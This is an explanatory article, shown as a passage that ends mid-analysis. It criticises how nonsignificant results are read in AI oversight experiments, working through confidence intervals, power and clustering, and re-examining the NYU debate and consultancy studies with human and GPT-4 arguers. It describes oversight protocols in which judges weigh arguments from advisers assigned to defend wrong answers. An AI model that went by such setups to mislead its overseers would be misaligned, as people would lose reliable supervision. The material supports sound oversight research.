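# Misreading nonsignificant results in AI oversight research papers and commentary

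## What a nonsignificant result can and cannot show

Scalable oversight is a field of AI safety research that looks for ways a weaker or less informed overseer can accurately supervise a more capable AI system. Since 2022, researchers have run experiments on several such methods, mostly testing whether a method helps an overseer pick the correct answer more often. Many of the comparisons are statistically nonsignificant, meaning that the p-value, a measure of how surprising the data would be if the method made no difference, is above a chosen threshold, usually 0.05. Titles, abstracts, forum comments and news articles often present such a result as evidence that the method does not help or, if the observed difference favored the method, that it does. Neither conclusion follows from nonsignificance. The conclusions a nonsignificant result can support depend mostly on how precise the study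 was.

### A typical judge experiment

The judge, a person or a weaker model, must choose between two answers to a question, only one of them correct. By design, the judge lacks the information or skill to answer alone. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) withheld information. Its questions were about science-fiction stories, about 28,000 characters long on average, that the judges never saw. The judges had only the arguments of experts who had access to the story and the short passages those experts quoted. General knowledge is almost no help because the plots are fictional. The outcome is accuracy, the share of judgments that are correct, and a judge who guesses will be right about half the time.

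In debate, two debaters argue for opposing answers before a judge. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it for AI in 2018, on the hypothesis that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In consultancy, a common baseline, a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is correct half the time, so the judge cannot simply trust the adviser. Amplification, broadly defined, is any method that strengthens a human overseer with AI help or by splitting a task into parts. For example, a model might write critiques of an answer for the human to read.

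The choice of baseline matters a lot. Debate might beat consultancy, where a single adviser has no opponent and is dishonest half the time, and still do no better than giving the judge only the source text. Whatever the baseline, the result is usually the difference between two percentages.

### p-values, intervals and power

Suppose judges are right 78% of the time with debate and 72% of the time with consultancy. The gap of 6 percentage points may reflect a real benefit of debate, or it may reflect luck, such as which judges happened to get which questions. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), which sets out the American Statistical Association's position, informally defines a p-value as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a result equal to or more extreme than the one observed. The model normally includes a null hypothesis, here that debate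 and consultancy lead to the same accuracy.

Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that a p-value tests every assumption behind the calculation, including the assumption that nobody picked the analysis for its result. The calculation also starts by supposing that the null hypothesis is true, so the p-value cannot be the probability that it is true. For example, a p-value of 0.40 does not mean there is a 40% chance that debate makes no difference.

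A confidence interval comes from running the same test against many hypotheses, such as a true difference of 1 point, 2 points, or 10 points, and computing a p-value for each. The differences with a p-value above 0.05 make up the 95% confidence interval, the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data under the model. If the model is right, intervals built this way will contain the true difference in 95% of studies over the long run. The 95% describes the procedure, not any single interval, which either contains the true difference or does not. A result is nonsignificant at the 0.05 level when zero lies inside the interval, and the next step is to check which other effect sizes the interval includes.

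For two percentages the calculation is short. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives both parts of it: the standard error of a single proportion, and the rule that the squared standard errors of two independent estimates add up. Write $a_1$ and $a_2$ for the two accuracies and $n_1$ and $n_2$ for the numbers of judgments. The standard error of the difference, roughly the size of the error that chance alone typically produces, is then

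$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{a_1(1-a_1)}{n_1} + \frac{a_2(1-a_2)}{n_2}}$$

and the 95% interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the observed difference to 1.96 above it.

In a hypothetical study with 100 judgments in each of two groups and accuracy near 75% in both, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is √(2 × 0.75 × 0.25 / 100) ≈ 0.061, or about 6 percentage points. An observed difference must therefore reach about 12 points, twice the standard error, to be significant at the 5% level.

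Power is the probability that a study will find a significant result if an effect of a stated size exists. For 80% power, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors, which is 0.84 beyond the significance threshold. In the invented study, that is about 17 points, such as 66.5% versus 83.5%. The study has a 37% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points and about a 13% chance of detecting one of 5 points. To reach 80% power, the researchers would need nearly 300 judgments in each group for a 10-point difference and nearly 1,200 for a 5-point difference.

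Seventeen points is a lot in this field because judge experiments leave little room for improvement. Michael and colleagues estimated that accuracy on their questions could reach only about 92.5%, since some questions were arguable or had a wrong answer marked as correct. With a baseline of 75%, a perfect procedure would gain 17.5 points. A study with 100 judgments per group could reliably detect only gains of about 15 points or more from that baseline (the standard error shrinks somewhat as accuracy approaches 100%). A procedure that achieved half the possible gain would therefore produce a nonsignificant result more often than not.

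Researchers use power to plan a study. Greenland and colleagues advise against using it to interpret the data afterward, since power computed from the observed difference is only the p-value in another form. The confidence interval is better for interpretation.

### Two studies with the same p-value

Studies with matching p-values show most clearly how much the confidence interval adds. Both studies in this table are invented, and the calculation treats every judgment as independent.

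| | Study A | Study B |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments per group | 100 | 10,000 |
| Accuracy with debate | 78% | 75.3% |
| Accuracy with consultancy | 72% | 74.7% |
| Difference | 6 points | 0.6 points |
| Standard error | 6.1 points | 0.61 points |
| 95% confidence interval | −6 to +18 points | −0.6 to +1.8 points |
| p-value | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Study B comes close to showing what people usually mean by "debate makes no difference". A benefit of more than 2 points fits its data poorly, and few people would adopt a costly procedure for a smaller one. Study A was too small to show whether debate is very helpful or mildly harmful. Someone who sees only "p = 0.33" cannot know which of the two studies produced it. As Wasserstein and Lazar point out, a p-value does not measure the size of an effect, and large effects may produce unimpressive p-values when the sample is small.

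A researcher can test directly whether an effect is negligible by using an equivalence test. The researcher decides in advance what range of effects is too small to matter, then tests whether the effect lies within that range.

### Reading nonsignificance as no effect

The most common misreading is to conclude that a procedure makes no difference because p is above 0.05. In the classic warning from medicine, *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) objected to calling trials with nonsignificant results "negative", because the word suggests the trial has shown there is no difference when usually it has only failed to show that there is one. Their example is a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins, octreotide and sclerotherapy. The trialists had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100, which gave them a 5% chance of reaching significance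 even if a clinically worthwhile difference existed. They still concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although the confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

Such a conclusion fails because, as Wasserstein and Lazar explain, a relatively large p-value is not evidence for the null hypothesis. Many other hypotheses may fit the data equally well or better. In *Banishing “Black/White Thinking”*, Born (2019) teaches students to look for one of these, the "counternull", which is as far from the estimate as zero is, but on the other side. The estimate in Study A is 6 points, so the counternull is 12. The study therefore supports a 12-point benefit exactly as well as it supports "no difference".

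Counting nonsignificant studies can also mislead, because together they may provide evidence of an effect. Greenland and colleagues point out that five studies of the same hypothesis, each with p = 0.10, yield a combined p-value of 0.01 by a standard method. Altman and Bland describe a real case involving the clot-dissolving drugs (mostly streptokinase) that doctors give after heart attacks. Only five of 24 trials were individually significant, yet an overview found that the drugs reduced mortality by 22%. The lack of significance in most trials had long delayed recognition of the drugs' value.

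Researchers disagree about which wordings misreport a nonsignificant result. *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology* (Murphy, Merz and colleagues, 2025) classified statements from published articles. It accepted "we did not find an effect" but counted "men and women do not differ" as an error, along with softer statements, such as that two groups were similar. Greenland and colleagues are stricter: they consider even "no evidence of an effect" a mistake unless the observed difference is exactly zero, because any other difference is some evidence of an effect. The looser standard seems fairer for a sentence in an abstract, provided the estimate and its interval appear nearby, but "debate does not help" is an error under both standards.

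### Reading a trend as support

The opposite mistake is to treat a favourable but nonsignificant difference as a finding. Study A might report that debate improved judge accuracy by 6 points, or that the results "trend toward" a benefit, and then treat the benefit as established in its discussion section. But the interval extends down to −6 points, and the data are about as compatible with no effect as with a 12-point improvement.

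Reporting the 6-point difference is fine. It is the single value most compatible with the data, and later researchers need it to combine studies. The error is to report the direction of the difference without its uncertainty. It is also easy to make this error selectively. A researcher who would call Study A's +6 points "encouraging" would probably have called −6 points "no significant difference", although both are equally far from zero.

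A significant result from a small study can also be misleading. With 100 judgments per group, only observed differences of about 12 points or more are significant. If the true benefit of debate is 6 points, every significant result in debate's favour from a study of this size will overstate the benefit by a factor of at least two.

### Comparing significance labels

A subtler mistake is to conclude that two effects in a study differ because one is significant and the other is not. For example, someone might write that "debate helps with human debaters but not with AI debaters" when nobody has tested the difference between the two effects. Gelman and Stern (2006) state the objection in their title, *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant*.

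Born applies their numbers to two drugs. Drug A has an effect of 25 with a standard error of 10, which gives p = 0.012. Drug B has an effect of 10 with the same standard error, which gives p = 0.32. When Born asks a class whether A is significantly better than B, most students vote yes. But the difference between the drugs is 15 with a standard error of 14, which gives p = 0.29, so it is not significant.

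The same arithmetic applies to judges. Suppose debate beats consultancy by 13 points with human debaters (p = 0.03) and by 5 points with AI debaters (p = 0.41), with 100 judgments in each of the four groups and accuracy near 75%. These results give little reason to look for an explanation of why AI debaters fail, because the two benefits differ by 8 points with a standard error of 8.7, so p is about 0.36. The true difference between the benefits would have to be about 24 points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Experiments large enough to test whether debate helps are usually far too small to detect differences in that benefit between groups.

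Two results can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold without differing much from each other, even when neither p-value is close to the threshold. Gelman's blog post *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) compares a p-value of 0.2, which almost everyone would dismiss, with one of 0.005, which most would call strong. These correspond to estimates 1.28 and 2.81 standard errors from zero. If they come from two identical experiments, the estimates differ by only 1.1 standard errors of their difference, an unremarkable amount. Greenland and colleagues give an example of two trials with exactly the same observed effect, a difference of 3. The standard error is 2 in one trial and 1 in the other, so the p-values are 0.13 and 0.003, and only the second result is labeled significant.

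Two estimates can differ significantly even when their 95% intervals overlap. Many readers make a related mistake with error bars in figures, assuming that overlap means no significant difference. Intervals that do not overlap do imply a significant difference (given the same assumptions), but the reverse does not hold. Greenland and colleagues give the intervals 1.04 to 4.96 and 4.16 to 19.84, which overlap although the test of the difference gives p = 0.03. In all these cases, the remedy is to compute the difference and its interval.

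### Adjusted p-values

A study that runs several tests is more likely to get a significant result by chance, and researchers often correct for this by raising the p-values. The raised values are called adjusted p-values and are capped at 1. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. Holm's method is a little less severe. With three tests, it multiplies the smallest p-value by three, the next by two and the largest by one, then raises any later value that would fall below an earlier one to match it. P-values of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.30 become 0.06, 0.08 and 0.30, so the first two are no longer significant at the 0.05 level. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing language models, recommends applying the correction to every pairwise comparison, including those a researcher might prefer to leave out.

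The adjustment guards against false positives but lowers power, and it produces p-values that are easy to misread. An ordinary p-value of 1 would mean that the observed difference was exactly zero, but an adjusted p-value of 1 may mean only that the value was capped. With three tests, the Bonferroni correction multiplies a p-value of 0.40 by three to get 1.2, which is then capped at 1. "Adjusted p = 1.00" looks like proof of no difference, but it is compatible with a sizeable difference in a small study.

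### Why repeated judgments count for less

The calculations so far treat each judgment as independent, which is seldom true in judge experiments. Recruiting and training people is expensive, so researchers ask each judge for many judgments and reuse many questions. A careful judge tends to be right repeatedly, and a misleading question misleads many judges. The tenth judgment from the same person therefore adds less information about judges in general than a first judgment from somebody else would.

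Statisticians call such groups of related observations clusters and measure the loss with a quantity called the design effect. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives it as

$$DE = 1 + \rho\,(m - 1)$$

where $m$ is the number of observations in each cluster and $\rho$ is the intra-cluster correlation, the proportion of the total variance that comes from differences between clusters. In practice most values of $\rho$ lie between 0 and 0.20. Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the number of independent observations that would carry the same information.

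If the 100 judgments in each group of the invented study came from ten judges, ten apiece, with $\rho$ = 0.1, the design effect would be 1.9. The 100 judgments would carry as much information as about 53 independent ones, the standard error would rise from 6.1 to 8.4 points, and the true difference that the study would detect 80% of the time would rise from 17 points to about 24. Even a tiny correlation can greatly increase the standard error if the clusters are big. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials*, a methodological paper on medical studies, calculates that with $\rho$ = 0.01 and 100 observations per cluster, a standard error that ignores the clustering is too small by a factor of 1.41.

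Questions form clusters too. Miller computed standard errors for Anthropic's models on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. The usual formula gave 0.44, and a version that accounted for the clusters gave 1.34, about three times as large. Brain imaging researchers have the same problem with the pictures or words they show to volunteers. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* observes that most researchers would distrust a comparison of five highly variable people with five others, yet many make essentially the same comparison with stimuli. By the same reasoning, an oversight experiment with 200 judges and five questions is small if the aim is to learn about questions in general.

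Dependence can also make a study's estimate more precise. If the same questions appear in both conditions, an easy question raises accuracy in both, and taking the difference question by question removes that shared effect. Miller recommends this paired analysis where practicable. With a correlation of 0.5 between the scores in the two conditions, it would reduce the standard error in the invented study from 6.1 to 4.3 points. Similarly, if the same judges work in both conditions, comparing each judge's scores across conditions largely removes the effect of general skill. The design effect above applies to judges who each work in only one condition.

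Analysts who ignore clusters generally get intervals that are too narrow and p-values that are too small, as *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* notes for medical surveys. A barely significant benefit may therefore not be significant once clustering is accounted for. A null result also excludes less than it appears to, because its true interval is wider than the published one. Michael and colleagues ran 413 sessions with a pool of 19 people, and they concede in a footnote that the assumption of independence "is not strictly true" because they used several questions about each story, held more than one debate on some questions, and had a different mix of participants in each condition. They kept the simple tests for their main results and put robustness checks in an appendix.

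## The two 2022 studies whose titles say debate does not help

In 2022 a group at New York University ran two experiments on whether arguments for competing answers help people answer questions about a story they have no time to read. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, April 2022) tested a single argument for each answer. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, October 2022) added a round of rebuttals. The titles are equally definite, but the evidence for the first is much stronger. The first experiment collected thousands of judgments from 194 people, while the main statistical test in the second seems to have used data from 13.

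Both experiments, like Michael and colleagues' 2023 study, took their questions from QuALITY, a multiple-choice dataset about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Bowman, the head of the group, wrote in the forum post *A Small Negative Result on Debate* (2022) that reading one of the texts takes about 20 minutes and that people with no time limit get about 90% of the questions right. The researchers wanted to know whether arguments could bring hurried judges closer to that figure.

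### One argument for each answer

Fourteen freelance writers wrote the arguments, because the language models of early 2022 handled long texts poorly. The writers read the stories in full. Each question had a correct answer and a tempting wrong one, and a writer defended one of them in at most 500 characters, supported by one to three short quotations from the story, called snippets. When a judge chose the answer a writer had defended, the writer earned 10 cents if it was correct and 50 cents if it was wrong. The arguments for the two answers were independent, so neither rebutted the other.

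The judges were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They could read the question for as long as they liked, then had 90 seconds with the story and any help their condition offered, plus 30 seconds to choose an answer. In the passage condition (P), they saw only the story. In the passage and snippet condition (PS), they also saw the snippets for both answers and could click on one to jump to it in the story. In the full condition (PSA), they saw the arguments as well.

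In each condition, three different workers judged each question, and the results give every question a score out of three. Workers rotated through the three conditions in a counterbalanced order, and nobody judged the same question twice. This design is good for comparing conditions because the same workers and questions appear in all of them.

### Helpful compared with what

Judges were most accurate in PS and least accurate in P. The main text shows this only in a chart of how many of the three judges got each question right, without percentages. An appendix gives the percentages, split by how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. Some wrong answers had fooled readers in a hurry, some were considered the best decoy by people who read the whole story, and about half met both criteria. The last two columns below are differences calculated from the published figures.

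| Why the researchers picked the wrong answer | P | PS | PSA | PSA minus PS | PSA minus P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both criteria | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% | −1.6 | +3.7 |
| Fooled hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% | −2.8 | +1.0 |
| Best decoy for full readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% | −4.6 | +5.2 |

In every row, judges with arguments and snippets (PSA) did worse than judges with snippets alone (PS) and better than judges with neither (P). "Does not help" is therefore true only if the baseline is PS. Parrish and colleagues write in their introduction that the explanations do not improve accuracy over the "baseline conditions", in the plural, but accuracy was higher in PSA than in P.

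PS is the right baseline for asking whether the arguments add anything to the quotations, but it is less clearly right for asking whether debate helps. Each debater chose snippets to support an assigned answer, and quoting evidence is a large part of debating, so a judge in PS already sees part of a debate. Someone deciding between holding a debate and leaving judges alone with the text would compare PSA with P, where the figures are roughly 2 to 4 points higher with debate. But someone who already had both the snippets and the arguments would have no reason, on these figures, to show judges the arguments.

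The paper reports no significance test or confidence interval for the difference between PSA and PS, though it does report p-values for smaller matters, such as judges' slight preference for longer arguments (p = 0.001). The result in the title therefore can't strictly be called nonsignificant.

They did test something related in a survey of 91 workers. Those who reported reading the snippets were significantly more accurate than those who did not, but accuracy in PSA did not differ significantly between workers who reported reading the arguments and those who reported ignoring them. The second comparison is weak evidence that arguments are useless, because only 21 workers clearly described ignoring the arguments, compared with 51 who used them, and the workers chose for themselves whether to read them.

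### How precise the first result is

The published counts are enough to calculate a rough interval for the missing comparison. The calculation assumes that every question in the released data went through all three conditions and that the appendix percentages apply to those questions.

The release contains 2,944 arguments, half of them for correct answers, so it covers 1,472 questions. With three judgments per question in each condition, there were 4,416 judgments per condition and 13,248 in all. The experiment was probably larger, since the group withheld arguments about stories in QuALITY's private test set. About half of the questions met both criteria for the wrong answer. Overall accuracy was between 2.2 and 3.1 points lower in PSA than in PS, depending on how the other half divides between the remaining rows of the table.

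If every judgment were independent, the standard error of that difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.73 \times 0.27}{4416} + \frac{0.71 \times 0.29}{4416}} \approx 0.0096$$

or just under 1 point. The 95% interval would run from −4.1 to −0.3 points for the smaller gap and from −5.0 to −1.2 for the larger one. Both intervals exclude zero, so on this calculation the arguments made judges significantly *less* accurate.

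However, the judgments were not independent. The average worker made about 23 of them in each condition, and each question received three. Because the two conditions shared workers and questions, comparing them removes some of this dependence, but not the part that arises when the effect of the arguments varies by worker or question. Arguments may mislead some workers more than others, and some questions probably came with an unusually convincing argument for a wrong answer.

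Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, studied this problem in human ratings of computer-written summaries. They simulated ratings using a statistical model that allowed raters to differ in how harsh they were and in which summarizing system they preferred. Standard tests that ignored these differences produced up to eight times as many false positives as they should have. In the debate experiment, workers' accuracy in PS correlated only weakly with their accuracy in PSA (0.15), so using the same workers in both conditions may not have cancelled out much of the variation between workers.

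A pessimistic design effect of 4 would double the standard error to 1.9 points. The interval would then run from −5.9 to +1.5 for the smaller gap and from −6.8 to +0.6 for the larger one. The evidence of harm would no longer be significant, but a worthwhile benefit would still fit the data poorly. Judges in PS scored about 17 points below unhurried readers, and the arguments are unlikely to have closed even a tenth of that distance.

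This null result is therefore much more precise than its reporting shows. It resembles the invented Study B, with its 10,000 judgments per group, more than Study A. Even with the doubled standard error, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a true benefit of a little over 5 points. A proper analysis should be possible, because the group released the judgments along with the arguments. It would have to account for both workers and questions. There were 194 workers, and *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values in language models, cites about 50 clusters as the usual minimum for the standard correction.

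The estimate is precise only for this task. Judges who had several minutes, or who read arguments that responded to each other, might have gained more. The scoring may also explain some of the deficit, since a judge who ran out of time counted as wrong and the arguments took time to read. This effect was probably small, because the median judge finished well within the limit, in 57 seconds in PSA and 54 in PS.

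### From "no clear effect" to the title

The most cautious wording is in the body of the paper. In the results, Parrish and colleagues conclude that there is "no clear effect of the arguments". In the discussion, they say explanations will likely help in some tasks and that their study "is not strong evidence against the broad potential usefulness" of debate. They also suggest a reason for the result. Debate may get its strength from counter-arguments that point out the other side's flaws, and their debaters had no chance to make counter-arguments.

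The abstract is a little firmer but still careful: "We do not find that explanations in our set-up improve human accuracy". This wording meets the looser standard for reporting a null result, which Murphy and colleagues applied to psychology articles, although it comes without an estimate or interval. The introduction uses the unqualified "do not improve", but the next sentence adds that the result may be specific to the task. The title is just as unqualified and omits both that caveat and the time limit, although Bowman's post describes the whole experiment as a test of whether people can answer reliably under a time limit.

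The title fits the data better than a more modest sentence in the conclusion, where the authors write that the set-up had "little to no effect on accuracy". That sentence rules out a sizeable effect in either direction, but the intervals above include a loss of 5 or 6 points. "Does not help" rules out only a benefit, which the data count against. But the title is too broad, because it reads as a fact about single-turn debate and human beings in general, and the experiment covered only one kind of hurried reading.

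Bowman was more careful about scope in the April 12 forum post. The post overstates the null by claiming that judges had "the same low accuracy" with and without the arguments. But unlike most reports of null results in this field, it is clear about how much the result should count: the title calls the result small, and the post describes it as a "very slight update" toward thinking debate is hard to use in practice, too slight to change most readers' views.

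### Adding a round of rebuttals

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who proposed debate in 2018, replied to Bowman's post that multi-turn debates could probably handle these questions. If they could not, he wrote, that would be significant evidence about debate or about human reasoning. As a first step toward finding out, the October study had professional writers write a counter-argument to each argument from the first study.

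The researchers replaced the large crowd of judges with a small group of freelancers. They hired 32 from 144 applicants, ran a pilot, and kept the 16 who performed best in it once they could see the story. These judges judged each question twice, after the opening arguments and again after the counter-arguments, with up to five minutes each time. In the comparison condition, they saw the story and the snippets from both rounds but no arguments. The researchers left out the passage-only condition because they considered the benefit of snippets established.

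Judges answered on a seven-point slider, with the midpoint for abstaining. Under the first incentive scheme, called "simple", abstaining paid best unless a judge was at least 60% sure. Judges were more confident than the researchers expected, so a second scheme raised the threshold to 75%. The table gives the published share of correct answers, counting abstentions as not correct, followed by accuracy among the questions judges answered, calculated here from the published shares of correct and incorrect answers.

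| Incentive scheme and judgment | Correct, snippets only | Correct, with arguments | Accuracy when answering, snippets only | Accuracy when answering, with arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, first | 74.8% | 72.8% | 81.4% | 78.1% |
| Simple, second | 74.8% | 72.2% | 81.0% | 77.7% |
| Encourage abstaining, first | 63.3% | 60.6% | 82.2% | 82.0% |
| Encourage abstaining, second | 66.7% | 64.7% | 83.0% | 82.9% |

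Under the simple scheme, judges who saw arguments were correct 2.0 and 2.6 points less often on the two judgments. Excluding abstentions, the gap is 3.3 points for both. Under the stricter scheme, the gap nearly disappears when abstentions are excluded. The rebuttals made no visible difference either way.

Poor writing probably doesn't explain the result. When members of the group rated a sample of the arguments and counter-arguments out of ten, all four types averaged above 7, and 85% to 90% of the counter-arguments clearly responded to the argument they were meant to attack. The raters did notice that some questions, such as those about a story's mood, were open to real dispute. Beth Barnes, who had run her own debates about long texts, commented under Bowman's post that debaters often cannot explain why a passage seems to them to imply something, so they have little to argue with. The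 form of the debate may also matter less than the group hoped. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later experiment with AI judges on code and logic problems, full debates did no better than an opening speech alone.

### A test on 13 judges

Parrish and colleagues tested these differences with a repeated-measures analysis of variance (ANOVA). The study had three factors with two levels each: arguments or none, first or second judgment, and one incentive scheme or the other. Each judge has a score in all eight combinations, so the analysis can compare judges with themselves. For each factor, it measures how large the average change between the two levels is relative to how much that change varies from judge to judge. This ratio, suitably scaled, is called F.

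With abstentions removed, the authors found no significant effect of any factor on accuracy and no significant interaction (one factor's effect depending on another). In a second ANOVA, on the full slider scale, they found an effect of the incentive scheme (F(1,12) = 13.2, p < 0.01). They give no F, p-value or interval for the effect of the arguments.

The numbers in parentheses are degrees of freedom. The first is the number of levels minus one. For a two-level factor in this design, the second is the number of judges minus one, so F(1,12) implies that the analysis included 13 judges, three fewer than the researchers had selected. A repeated-measures ANOVA normally drops anyone who lacks a score in one of the combinations, which may explain the difference.

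Thirteen judges is a small sample for a claim about people in general, however many answers each judge gave. Steen and Markert found in their simulations that a study with few raters has less power even when the analysis is correct.

The published percentages do not show how much the effect of arguments varied between judges, so any interval requires an assumption. A standard deviation of 10 points across judges is reasonable, since chance alone would produce 8 points if each judge answered 50 questions in each condition with 80% accuracy. With 13 judges, the 95% interval would then extend 6 points on either side of the estimate. Under the simple scheme, it would run from about −9 to +3, and the study would have at least an 80% chance of detecting a true effect only if that effect were about 8.5 points or larger. The second study had better judges and gave them more time, but on this assumption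 it constrains the effect of arguments considerably less than the first.

### A denial and a trend in the same paper

The abstract of the two-turn paper reports that people "perform similarly" with or without arguments, and concludes that "debate is not a helpful format" for reading-comprehension questions. This treats a nonsignificant result as evidence of no effect. The estimates lean against a benefit, but a test on 13 judges cannot establish that performance was similar.

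Parrish and colleagues then make the opposite mistake with the same numbers, treating a nonsignificant drop in accuracy as evidence of harm. In the introduction, they write that under the weak incentive to abstain, accuracy gets "slightly *worse*" with arguments, and do not mention significance. In the results, they call arguments "slightly harmful" and note in parentheses that the difference is not significant. In the conclusion, they omit that note and call debate "potentially harmful to human accuracy".

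The researchers also contrast the two incentive schemes, suggesting that arguments may do more harm when little is at stake and none when the stakes are higher. They used an ANOVA to test whether the effect of arguments depended on the scheme and found no significant interaction. The word "may" makes the contrast a hypothesis, which is reasonable to test in a larger study, but the paper presents it as something the finding suggests.

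The first study adds support for the suspicion of harm raised by the second. Its gap was about the same size and in the same direction, and it had far more judges. The two results are not independent, though, because the second study reused the stories, questions and opening arguments of the first. A quirk in that material would affect both. Together, the results justify a suspicion that arguments of this kind slightly mislead hurried readers. The authors could have combined the data and argued for this openly.

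The second paper also describes the first study's result more firmly than the first paper did. Its abstract states that previous research "has shown" that a single turn of arguments "is not helpful to humans". Its introduction states that the arguments do not improve accuracy "compared to relevant baselines", which corrects the earlier slip about the passage-only condition. The second paper omits the first paper's statement that it was not strong evidence against debate, so a reader who knew the first study only through the second would not know that the same authors had included that caveat.

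Another claim in the retelling is better supported. The authors write that they previously "showed" that snippets raise accuracy. The first paper reports no test of that comparison either, but by the same calculation as before, the benefit of snippets was between 4.6 and 7.6 points. That is more than twice the standard error, even after doubling the standard error to allow for clustering.

### The case for the titles

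Both titles are short, and they limit their claims by naming the task and the number of turns. A reader who concludes from them that debate fails in general has overlooked those limits. The titles also made null results easy to find. A researcher planning a similar study would have learned much less from a neutral title such as "An Experiment on Single-Turn Debate". Bowman had written up the first experiment earlier than usual, partly because some of the authors had constraints that made it worthwhile, and Christiano replied that it was a shame people do not normally publish early and negative results.

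Titles that state a finding may also mislead readers less than editors fear. *Do declarative titles affect readers' perceptions of research findings?* (Wager, Altman and colleagues, 2016) describes a trial in which 144 doctors and students read an abstract about a fictitious drug. Half saw a title stating that the drug reduces pain, and the rest saw one that named only the comparison. Readers then marked their confidence in the drug on a 100-millimeter line. After adjustment for how generously each group had rated an earlier abstract, confidence was 2.4 millimeters lower in the group with the assertive title, with an interval from −8.5 to +3.6. An increase of more than about 4 millimeters therefore fits the data poorly. But these readers had the abstract in front of them and were attending lectures on weighing evidence, so the trial does not cover people who see only a title in a list of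 references. Wager and colleagues report their null result well, giving the interval and concluding that the study neither supports nor challenges bans on such titles.

The title "Single-Turn Debate Did Not Help" would have been no longer than the present-tense original, and it would have described an experiment instead of stating a general rule. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, asked 432 people and two chatbots to rate 18 scientific conclusions in different wordings. The raters judged present-tense generalizations, such as "statins reduce" heart problems, to apply more widely than past-tense versions, by 0.36 points on a five-point scale. They found the past-tense versions very slightly more credible. None of the 18 conclusions denied an effect, so the result extends to "does not help" only by analogy.

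The present tense also makes the titles seem to contradict later ones, although the data do not conflict. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) and *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) both used questions from QuALITY. The judges in 2022 could search the story themselves, unlike the judges in 2023, so debate served a different purpose. Someone who reads only the titles will miss this and think the later studies overturned the 2022 findings.

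The first study's title only needed the past tense, because the data do count against a worthwhile benefit on that task. The second title also needed weaker wording. "No Clear Benefit from Two-Turn Debate on Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions" would have been about as short, and it is the most that a nonsignificant test on 13 judges can support.

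## The 2023 study of human debate and its nonsignificant comparisons

In 2023 the same New York University group published a positive result in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Michael and colleagues reported that judges chose the correct answer in 84% of debates between people but in only 74% of consultancies by people (p = 0.04). The title refers to that comparison. The experiment also had two conditions in which an AI system did the arguing, and none of the accuracy comparisons involving those conditions is significant. In one place the paper treats such a comparison as showing no difference, and in another it treats two of them as evidence of a trend.

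### Four conditions and one pool of judges

Many of the 19 participants were competitive debaters. Lead author Julian Michael says in a later talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, that the group hired half of the university's debate team. Usually two or three participants read a given story and argued about its questions, and the others judged without seeing the story.

Both debaters opened at the same time and then took turns, with up to 750 characters of argument and 250 of quotation per speech. After each round, the judge stated a probability for each answer and could ask questions, ask for more evidence or end the session. The judge's score was the logarithm of the final probability given to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each round. Judges therefore did best by reporting what they believed and stopping when another round was unlikely to teach them much. A consultant had as much space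 as two debaters. The judge knew which answer the consultant had to defend, but not whether it was correct.

In the two AI conditions, GPT-4 took the place of the human debaters or consultant. People judged all four conditions.

| Condition | Sessions | Correct judgments | Accuracy | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 130 | 84% | 2.7 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 71 | 74% | 4.0 |
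| AI debate | 87 | 68 | 78% | 3.8 |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 61 | 80% | 4.2 |

The paper gives only percentages, so the numbers of correct judgments are reconstructions. For three of the conditions, only one whole number rounds to the published figure. For human debate, both 129 and 130 would fit, but a table of judges' mistakes shows that 130 is right, because every percentage in its debate column corresponds to a whole number of mistakes out of 24. The consultancy column fits 25 mistakes, which agrees with 71 correct. One appendix table lists 155 human debates instead of 154, a discrepancy too small to matter. The group released its raw data as *Data for "Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts"* (Michael, Rein and Bowman, 2023), so other researchers can check the counts.

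The researchers did not run the four conditions side by side. They collected all the consultancies and AI debates later in the project, and the pool of participants changed between spring and summer. Medical researchers have the same difficulty with platform trials, which add new treatments while they are running. *On model-based time trend adjustments in platform trials with non-concurrent controls* warns that comparing a new treatment with patients who enrolled before it was available can bias the result if anything else changed in the meantime. In the debate study, the bias could go either way. Judges had more general experience by the time the consultancies began, which would favor consultancy. But most of that experience came from human debates, and the judges were still learning how to question a consultant, which would favor debate.

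### A p-value on either side of 0.05

In the reconstructed counts, the benefit of human debate over human consultancy is 10.5 points. If every session is independent, the standard error is 5.3 points and the 95% interval runs from −0.03 to 20.9 points.

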